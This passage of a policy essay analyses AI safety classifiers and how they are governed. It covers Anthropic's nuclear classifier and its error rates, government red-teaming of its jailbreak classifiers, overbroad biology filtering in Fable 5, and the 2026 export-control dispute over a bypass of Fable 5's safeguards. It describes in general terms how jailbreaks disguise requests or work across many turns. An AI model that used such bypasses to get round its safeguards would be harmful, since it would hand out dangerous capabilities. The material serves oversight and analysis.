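2. **Classifier.** Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into software that labels conversations in real time.
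3. **Test prompts.** Starting from examples that the NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated artificial prompts, some concerning and some harmless. There were more than 300 of them, according to FedScoop.
4. **Checking.** Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which confirmed that the scores matched the correct labels.
5. **Refinement.** Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response to the NNSA's comments and repeated the cycle.
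6. **Deployment.** Anthropic began running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's live traffic.

The NNSA could not show Anthropic its classified knowledge, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. The artificial prompts let them check the classifier together without disclosing either.

Anthropic learned from the list what the government considered harmful, as American editors had from the wartime censorship code. But Claude's users cannot read the list, so they cannot check whether it is too broad.

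### What the 96% figure measures

In Anthropic's test the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly, the source of the headline figure of 96%.

These three numbers reveal roughly what was in the test. Every error was a concerning prompt that the classifier missed. If *h* is the share of prompts that were concerning, then 5.2% of *h* must equal the 3.8% of all prompts that it got wrong:

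0.052 × h = 0.038, so h ≈ 0.73

A test of 300 prompts would therefore have contained about 220 concerning prompts, of which the classifier missed 11, and about 80 harmless ones.

The accuracy figure depends on this mixture. With equal numbers of concerning and harmless prompts, the same classifier would have scored 97.4%. On live traffic, where almost everything is harmless, software that never flagged anything would be useless but still more than 99% accurate. The detection rate and false-positive rate are much more informative than accuracy.

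The classifier flagged none of the 80 harmless prompts, which Anthropic took to suggest that it would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. Eighty prompts are too few to show that. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of harmless conversations would still make no mistakes on 80 of them about one time in twenty (0.963⁸⁰ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a false-positive rate above 0.1% with the same confidence, Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 harmless prompts without an error.

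The detection rate is more reliable because it comes from about 220 prompts, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 97%. Both ranges apply to real conversations only if those conversations resemble the test. Anthropic acknowledged that its artificial prompts were clear examples of harmful or harmless exchanges and that real traffic was "more complex and surprising". It did not report whether the final scores came from fresh prompts or from ones it had already used to refine the classifier.

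### False alarms in a million conversations

Even a small false-positive rate matters when dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose Claude's users have one million conversations about nuclear subjects and 1 in 10,000 is concerning, so 100 are concerning and 999,900 are harmless. Suppose also the filter detects 95% of the concerning conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. These round numbers are illustrative, since Anthropic has not published the real ones.

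The filter would flag 95 of the 100 concerning conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be genuine. In general, if *b* is the share of conversations that are concerning, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are genuine is:

d × b ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b))

With *b* fixed at 1 in 10,000 and *d* at 95%, the result depends almost entirely on *f*:

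| False-positive rate | Genuine flags | False flags | Share of flags that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 95 | About 37,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 95 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | About 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | About 100 | 49% |

Anthropic's test could not distinguish these four filters, because any of them might have flagged none of the 80 harmless prompts. But they would require very different amounts of reading. At five minutes per flagged conversation, one person would need about 840 hours, or 21 weeks of full-time work, to review the output of the filter with a 1% rate, and about two days at 0.01%.

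A company can reduce how much people have to read by adding a second check. Suppose a slower program reviews everything the filter flags, keeping 90% of the genuine cases and clearing 99% of the false ones. About 86 genuine cases and 100 false ones would remain, so nearly half of what a person read would be genuine. But the second check would wrongly clear nine or ten genuine cases that the filter had caught.

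### What happened on live traffic

Anthropic also checks flagged conversations using what it calls hierarchical summarisation, which examines many of them together. During a period of conflict in the Middle East, many people asked Claude about nuclear weapons because they were in the news, and the classifier wrongly flagged some of these conversations. With the extra context, hierarchical summarisation correctly identified them as discussions of current events.

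This episode confirms that the real false-positive rate is above zero and shows that false alarms can arrive in bursts, because a crisis changes what thousands of people ask about at once. A team with enough staff for an ordinary week could fall behind when officials are most worried about nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's evidence of successful detection came from its own staff. Some of its red-teamers sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts as part of routine tests, and the classifier flagged them. The testers did not know that the classifier was running, so they could not have adapted their prompts to it. But Anthropic has not published how many of their prompts the classifier missed, the number of flags, the share that proved false, or the percentage of traffic it monitors. If Anthropic monitored 10% of traffic, the filter in the example would catch nine or ten of the 100 concerning conversations.

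The harm from a missed conversation depends on whether the filter blocks answers or alerts the company. Suppose a user starts ten concerning conversations and the classifier has an independent 5.2% chance of missing each one. At least one gets past it about 41% of the time. If the filter blocks answers, that user has a good chance of getting one. If it alerts the company, as the nuclear classifier does, the same ten conversations produce about nine alerts if all of them are monitored, so persistence makes the user more likely to be detected. In reality the chances are not independent, because a disguise that works once will often work again.

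### Does Claude know anything worth filtering?

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and thinks the classifier may be pointless. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan* reports her view that the promise to stop Claude helping someone build a nuclear weapon is "a magic trick and security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has none to protect.

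Anthropic publicly justified the classifier by writing that "as AI models become more capable" it has to watch whether they can give users dangerous technical knowledge.

Khlaaf is probably right that Claude did not learn from classified documents, but Claude could still be dangerous. Phillips had no access to classified documents either, and a model that can combine thousands of public sources might get further than he did as an undergraduate in 1976. The NNSA's tests may have shown how far Claude could get, but the results are secret, so neither Khlaaf nor Anthropic can use them to settle the argument in public. A filter can be useful even when the model knows very little, because it can flag a person who is trying to build a weapon.

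A better reason to doubt the classifier's value comes from the AI industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic founded with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, held workshops in 2025 with nuclear security experts and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The Forum's *Research Update* (2026) concluded that an attacker's main obstacle is getting high-quality nuclear material, and that knowledge matters less. The experts worried most about theft of that material and sabotage of nuclear facilities. An AI model might help an attacker by piecing together public information about a site, planning an attack or writing messages to deceive the staff.

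A conversation about a building's layout and its guards might contain no weapons physics, so a list of signs of weapons development could easily miss it. The forum also found it hard to distinguish harmful nuclear knowledge from general threats to infrastructure, so adding the missing signs would not be simple. The forum suggested that testing and strengthening the security of nuclear sites might do more good than focusing on what AI models can do.

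### Sharing the method with other companies

Anthropic promised to share its approach through the forum so that other developers could work with the NNSA in the same way. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool.

The forum's January 2026 update links to Anthropic's post but does not report that any other member has adopted the classifier. The update mostly concerns the security of civilian nuclear sites, a subject the participants chose partly because they could discuss it without highly classified information. It describes secrecy as a significant barrier for AI companies, which struggle to design tests or set thresholds without realistic details of the threat. The forum hopes to develop tests that need no classified information.

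The Frontier Model Forum has also adopted a kind of prepublication review for its own work. Its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page says the forum will release material on AI and nuclear threats only after careful review by experts, since a paper on the subject could itself spread dangerous information or draw attention to it.

Any company that copies the classifier will also depend on the NNSA to keep the list current, and that help is not guaranteed. In March, Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic after President Trump told agencies to stop using the company's technology.

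### What government testers found in other classifiers

The NNSA's published checks mainly tested whether the classifier labelled ordinary prompts correctly. Two other government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, tried to defeat the classifiers that Anthropic uses against jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model answer requests it should refuse. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the results.

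The testers found weaknesses in several versions, before and after Anthropic deployed them. Some attacks disguised a harmful request so that the classifiers did not recognise it. Others worked across many questions, which is more serious than a trick that unlocks one answer. Anthropic patched some flaws individually, but in one case it redesigned the system because a patch would have left it open to similar attacks.

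Anthropic deliberately made the testers' job easier by giving them prototypes, models with no protection, internal documents on the safeguards, and the classifiers' scores as they worked. A real attacker would have much less information and access, so the results show that skilled people can get past a classifier that performs well on plain requests, but not how often attacks succeed in practice. The nuclear classifier's 94.8% detection rate came from plain requests, and the rate is probably lower against somebody trying to deceive it.

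The company said long cooperation had uncovered flaws that a single evaluation would have missed. Fixing a known flaw is easier than finding the next one. Before Fable 5 returned to use in 2026, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked one reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. That figure applies only to that technique.

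### Broader filters in 2026

Biology is harder to filter than nuclear weapons because far more people have legitimate questions about it, and the same work can be used to cure people or to kill them. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from components of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply.

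Anthropic already had narrower classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. In 2025 it combined classifiers that block answers in real time with more powerful ones that look for jailbreaks offline, and it exempted some users from the restrictions. In June 2026 it released Fable 5 with new classifiers for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Others cover attempts to copy the model's abilities and work that could speed up development of the most advanced AI. When one of these classifiers is triggered in Anthropic's apps, an older, less capable model answers instead, and the user is told which model replied.

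Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company put coverage ahead of precision so that it could launch Fable 5 sooner. At first its filter blocked almost all biology questions. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a sometimes "comically" broad range of biology questions triggered the filter. Anthropic knew such broad blocking would frustrate people, but judged that the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months.

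Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company narrowed the filter that summer. The classifier learns from written rules that Anthropic calls a constitution. Staff rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training examples from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. In tests, biology-related fallbacks to the older model dropped by about 85%.

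Readers cannot work out the false-positive rate from that percentage alone. For example, if 95 of every 100 biology questions had triggered the filter at launch, an 85% cut would still leave about 14. Anthropic said the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no detection rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the filter now misses more dangerous requests. Anthropic also kept a safety margin, so the filter still blocks some questions that are very likely harmless.

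A fall in interventions can be hard to interpret, as an example from cybersecurity shows. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it reported about 60% fewer interventions per session for users of its coding tool. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of the change to a new rule that lets users find software vulnerabilities but not develop ways to exploit them. Some of the drop therefore came from narrowing the definition of a dangerous request, and the classifier itself may have improved by less than 60%.

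Anthropic has started to check who is asking, as well as what they ask, when the users are professional biologists. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted scientists a version of the model with looser biology safeguards. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and enrolled the first participants by September. This avoids much of the difficulty of guessing a stranger's purpose from a few sentences, but scientists not yet admitted to the programme get the weaker model for the same question.

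The filters seem to face real attempts at misuse. In September Anthropic said it had blocked efforts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons, according to PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026).

### Filters compared with paper review

| | NSA review of papers | Nuclear classifier | Fable 5 biology filter |
|---|---|---|---|
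| Speed | The NSA promised prompt replies but published no times | Real time | Real time |
| Scale | More than 500 papers by January 1988 | A percentage of Claude's traffic | General users of Fable 5 |
| Reasons given | "To the extent feasible" | Anthropic describes no notice to users | Apps name the model that answered, and software developers can receive a category of refusal |
| Appeal | A panel of five could advise | Anthropic describes none | Anthropic describes none for a single request, but professionals can apply for wider access |
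| Final decision | The author | Anthropic | Anthropic |

A filter's main advantages are speed and scale. No team of experts could read a million conversations the way NSA staff read papers, and a user would not wait days for an answer about a blood test. But a classifier can only sort text into categories, and it may see just a few lines, whereas a reviewer with a whole paper could consider its argument and ask the author to change a paragraph. The NSA objected to about 4.5% of the papers it had received by 1984. A 1% false-positive rate is lower, but in the example it would still produce 10,000 mistakes, each affecting someone who could not discuss the decision with a reviewer.

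Authors in the 1980s could also ignore the NSA and publish. A Fable 5 user cannot overrule the biology filter but can try another company's model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. Anthropic had cut the biology fallbacks within about two months of launch, so complaints and competition may have partly substituted for an appeals process. People whom the nuclear classifier wrongly flags are less likely to get a correction that way, because they may never learn that they were flagged.

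## Keeping an AI arrangement voluntary: orders and incentives in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed the executive order that ruled out mandatory licences for new AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or its sister model, Mythos 5. Officials had until August to write the voluntary framework, so the government gave its first order before companies had a procedure to follow.

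### The letter of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying system, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners who defend computer networks. Anyone could use Fable 5 with its filters on. A person who got past all the filters would have had the hacking tool that Anthropic was keeping from the public.

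Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past some of Fable 5's protections. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and White House officials asked the NSA to help review the problem, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). The NSA replied that it thought someone could strip away the protections. After a series of tense calls between officials and Anthropic, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June.

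Lutnick had used an is-informed letter, which requires one company to get a licence before exporting a named item and takes effect immediately, without public comment. The Commerce Department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. This one covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. In it, the department also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

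Americans could still have used both models legally. But Anthropic could not reliably check a user's nationality in real time, so it shut both off for everyone within hours.

### Does using a model count as an export?

The Commerce Department relied on two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets officials require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

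The regulation was a poor match for Lutnick's letter because it concerns particular countries, while his order covered all foreign nationals. Both a Canadian accountant and a Chinese officer needed a licence. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

It was also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. As in the cryptography disputes, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user types a question and reads an answer without ever seeing the model's weights or code. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests its members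 thought the rules did not already cover it.

The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has often complained about this practice. The Harvard Law Review essay answers with a comparison to object code. The rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to source code.

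Rozenshtein considered another theory, that some of a model's answers might be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build hacking tools. This theory would fit the government's concern better, but Lutnick's letter named the models and did not mention particular answers. Rozenshtein still found the authority plausible, and more plausible than the government's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada disagreed and sued on 23 June.

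Few officials had to agree to the letter. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, such as one company's request to sell to one foreign buyer, but they had no formal role in the decision to cut off every foreign user of two models.

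Kessler's answer did not settle the matter. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members from both parties had asked whether the department followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies. They also asked whether anyone had first asked Anthropic to pause voluntarily.

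### Two accounts of the bypass

On the government's side, David Sacks answered the question about a voluntary pause by writing that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks compared the result of the bypass to a working cyber weapon. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". Kessler denied that the letter was based on Jassy's telephone call and said the department had evaluated the risks of spreading the model.

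Anthropic responded that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. In the demonstration Anthropic had seen, Fable 5 found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

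The two sides disagreed about whether Anthropic's leaders could be reached. An official told Fox Business that the company had described Amodei as unreachable at a wellness retreat (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

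The design of Fable 5's filter helps explain why they disagreed so sharply about the same evidence. The filter blocks clearly dangerous requests and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find security flaws, which could come from an attacker or a defender. Like the company's biology filter, it also blocks a margin of requests that are probably harmless. A bypass can therefore let through a request that isn't dangerous. In the worst case, which Anthropic calls a universal jailbreak, one technique would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour.

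Anthropic put Amazon's technique in the mildest category. In later tests, it found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same.

These tests are good evidence of what the Amazon researchers obtained, but weaker evidence of what a more determined attacker could have obtained by developing the technique. That seems to have been the NSA's concern, though the agency has not published its reasoning. Anthropic has the better case on the public evidence, but nearly all of that evidence comes from Anthropic.

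The bypass also does not explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get past and was already limited to trusted partners. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported another reason, a fear that an organisation linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That fear would explain a ban on foreign users much better. If it was the main reason, the public argument about Fable's filters was partly irrelevant, and Anthropic could not have satisfied the government by fixing them.

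### How the government withdrew the controls

Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. In a second letter, he allowed Anthropic's own foreign employees and a list of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The list had more than 100 organisations, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*. He noted in the letter that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

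Fable 5 took four days longer. The classifier that Anthropic trained to block the Amazon technique also flagged more harmless requests from programmers. Researchers at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's testers thought well of the safeguards that Lutnick had considered inadequate.

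CAISI's part in the decision to send the letter is unclear. Kessler told the House committee that the centre handled the department's risk assessments. But Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy whom Mowshowitz quotes, said the centre had been under a stop-work order for most of the dispute. If Ball was right, it probably contributed little to the decision.

The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic published four commitments to the government at the same time:

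- **Early access.** Officials get earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them.
- **Warnings.** Anthropic tells the government quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- **Resources.** It sets up teams for joint research and gives the government computing power for tests.
- **Common standards.** It works with other companies towards a shared voluntary standard.

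Anthropic described these commitments as partly a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation, and it may have intended to offer some of them anyway. But it made them while it needed the department's permission to sell its best model, and the early access that the executive order had made optional became part of a settlement. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the licence requirement ended after the company agreed to security commitments.

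The dispute also led Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to begin drafting a scale for rating future bypasses. It has four criteria: how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored close to zero on the first. With an agreed scale, the two sides could have argued on 12 June about a score and the evidence for it. But the companies drafting the scale sell the models whose bypasses it would rate, so officials would need a say in where the serious levels begin.

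### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to release its next model, GPT-5.6, while Fable 5 was still offline. Two White House offices asked the company to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

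OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it began a preview of all three versions of the model, limited to about 20 companies, Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The limit applied even to Luna, the version designed for speed and low cost. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access one customer at a time, according to Quartz (2026). On 8 July the administration gave the company what Axios called a "green light" for a broad launch.

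OpenAI described the limited preview as part of its "ongoing engagement" with the government, but Altman announced it as "bad news". In a blog post quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, the company wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI said it had accepted the limits because it believed this was the strongest path to a wider release within weeks.

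Nobody has reported that officials threatened OpenAI, but they had little need to, because two weeks earlier the company had seen its main rival lose two models. OpenAI's explanation also implies that it did not expect releasing GPT-5.6 without the government's agreement to be faster. Still, OpenAI may have shared some of the government's worries about hacking and found the request reasonable, even if it disliked it.

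### Contracts, partners and the Pentagon

The government is also a large customer, and it had shown before the June letter that it would use its purchases as leverage. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, which the Miami Herald described as a national security blacklist. Anthropic was still fighting the designation in court in June. By then President Trump had also instructed agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, which put its work with the NNSA on the nuclear classifier in doubt.

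OpenAI signed a contract for classified military systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. About 600 Google employees signed a letter asking the company not to give in to the Pentagon. Google signed a contract anyway, which Mowshowitz attributed to the government's leverage over the company.

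Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks denied any connection between the Pentagon dispute and the export letter. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out "forever", and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. These facts don't prove retaliation, because Amazon's report was a separate cause and concerned only Fable. Still, because of them, another company could reasonably believe that a contract dispute would count against it when officials next judged one of its models.

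Choosing trusted partners gives officials a second kind of leverage. For two weeks in the summer, outside customers could use GPT-5.6 only if they were on a government-approved list, which gave those partners a head start. Amazon, which had reported the flaw in Fable 5, was both an investor in Anthropic and a provider of GPT-5.6 through its cloud service during the preview. There is no sign that Amazon reported the flaw to gain an advantage, but a published list of partners and the reasons for choosing them would have made that easier to check.

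### The September accord and the December auditors

Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the next arrangement, a one-page agreement, and circulated it before a White House lunch on 29 September. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, and OpenAI's president signed for his company.

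The signatories promised internal controls on their models, staff with enough authority to oversee them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to read the audit reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to the text, it might later make sense to turn the steps into law. The accord set no penalties or deadlines, and the companies were already taking some of the steps.

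In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball called the commitments a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposed and Congress could not agree on. The commitments were so mild that they show little about how the government treats a refusal. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six signatories and gave them a schedule, which Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline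 for finishing any of their work. At the meeting, the companies and the task force also repeated the government's view that the recent discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

An outside auditor could make a voluntary system stronger, because someone other than the company and the government would have seen the evidence. Ball had proposed a similar arrangement in June, in which private auditors would check companies and the government would supervise the auditors. The accord leaves out government supervision. Each company hires its own auditor, so an auditor that reports bad news may lose the client.

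Control of the government's checks has been moving closer to the president. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force. The request that PBS News described in November, for CAISI to report informally to a White House office, is another sign of this shift. White House staff had asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. If the same part of the government requests a delay and supervises the tests that might justify it, a company has fewer places to dispute the results.

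### Is this licensing in all but name?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has created a licensing system without authority from Congress. Officials decide what standard a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public gets it. In its view, the June letter implicitly threatened every developer, so the August framework was voluntary "in name only".

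The best evidence for this comes from Kessler himself. When a congressman asked him in July how the government could make the next company come forward, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. A procedure that officials back with the threat of an export ban is not voluntary in the ordinary sense, even if they never carry out the threat.

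The comparison with licensing makes the government's treatment of Anthropic look more predictable than it was. A licensing office publishes its criteria, and a company that meets them gets a document it can rely on. According to a person close to Anthropic quoted by the Miami Herald, the company had tested Fable 5 with the government before release and received its approval. Three days after launch, it still lost the right to serve foreign users. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, whose author has supported other attempts at AI oversight, objected most to the lack of any rules for switching a model off.

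The opposing argument is that officials cannot wait months to write a regulation if a skilled agency reports that the public may soon be able to use the most capable hacking model available. A company can also take a model on its own servers offline and restore it later unchanged. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. IAPP published a middle view, that the government used the wrong legal instrument for a contested safety intervention because it had no better one.

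The strength of that case depends on how much the bypass added to existing dangers. Suppose officials believed it raised the chance of a $10 billion attack during those weeks by one percentage point. The expected harm would be $100 million, and an outage that cost less than that would be worth it. But if attackers could get the same help from GPT-5.5, the bypass didn't raise the chance of an attack, and no outage was worth its cost. The shutdown also created a security risk, because network defenders lost Mythos 5.

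On Friday evening officials had a warning from a credible company, an assessment from the NSA and, by their account, a refusal from the developer. On that evidence, a pause of a few days to compare Fable 5 with other models was defensible. The rest of the 18 days is harder to defend, because Anthropic had named another model that could do the same thing on the first evening, and the comparison was not difficult to run. Kessler later held up the episode as a warning to other companies, which is even harder to defend.

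Anthropic's statement supported a legal power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Amodei had called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders two days before the letter. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure and court review. Court review has become more important since late June, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. Congress could still create a commission to license AI models, but it probably could not stop the president from dismissing the commissioners.

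### Can a company say no?

The events of 2026 include several requests and some refusals:

| Request | Company's answer | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Let the armed forces use Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons | Anthropic refused | A supply-chain blacklisting and a court fight |
| Fix or withdraw Fable 5 | Anthropic refused, according to Sacks | An export order the same day, which lasted 18 days |
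| Limit the launch of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI agreed | Approval for a broad launch after 12 days |
| Sign the September accord | Microsoft and Amazon did not | The accord provides for no penalty |

A company can apparently decline a general pledge, but it has less freedom to decline a request about a particular model once officials believe that the model is dangerous. Sacks presented the export order as the consequence of Amodei's refusal to withdraw Fable 5, so on the government's own account, Anthropic could not refuse that request for long.

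Refusing also hurt a company far more than agreeing did. OpenAI, which agreed, lost 12 days of general sales and kept some customers throughout. Anthropic, which refused, lost all sales of its two newest models for most of June, faced possible prosecution, and resumed sales with a filter that interfered with programmers' work more often. A small developer with one product might not survive a similar order. Participation would be a real choice only if the government promised not to treat a refusal by itself as evidence of danger and kept the people who judge models out of decisions about contracts.

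How often this happens is the hardest thing to learn. An is-informed letter is confidential by design. The public found out about this one because Anthropic announced it within hours and Bloomberg published the text four days later. A company that preferred to stay on good terms with the government could have blamed a technical fault. Even in December, reporters and the NSA disagreed about whether officials had asked companies to pause their cryptography research.

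The government could easily fix some of this. It could publish the voluntary framework, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked, and report every three months how many requests and is-informed letters it had sent to AI developers and how many companies had refused. Mayer Brown pointed to a category in the export rules for newly controlled items, which could be used for controls the government wanted to keep. The department could publish the technical limits that concern it there, so that every developer faced the same ones. The December commitments do not solve the problem, because they set no deadline for publishing what an auditor found.

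## Deciding how far the cryptography record applies to AI

In 1982 Wallerstein doubted that the cryptography review would suit other fields. Only a few dozen researchers worked on codes, and most of them were colleagues. The NSA used cryptography in its own work, so its staff understood the papers, and few papers threatened that work. Wallerstein wrote that other sciences lacked these characteristics, which made it far harder for officials to judge how a single paper might affect national security.

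Some writers on AI have drawn partial comparisons with older controls. The Harvard Law Review essay on the June 2026 export letter compared a model's answers with object code, which had mattered in the encryption cases. The Princeton post on "born secret" AI started from nuclear law. A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party compared Chinese AI models with Huawei's network equipment and DJI's drones. Those products spread for years before the federal government acted, and Congress then had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace the network equipment.

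Officials acted too late on Huawei. In cryptography they made the opposite mistake, imposing secrecy on two inventors' devices early and then having to withdraw it. The government can make both mistakes at once with AI if it is strict with the American companies it can reach and slow to deal with foreign models.

### A small field, an expert agency and few problem papers

Even fewer organisations build frontier AI than once worked on codes. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, counted five to ten American firms, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on its systems. Officials can easily talk to all of them. But while the cryptographers were mostly colleagues, these firms compete, and each may suspect that a delay will help a rival. The group is also no longer small once other countries are included. *Red Lines* (2026) counted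 at least seven Chinese developers that release capable open-weight systems.

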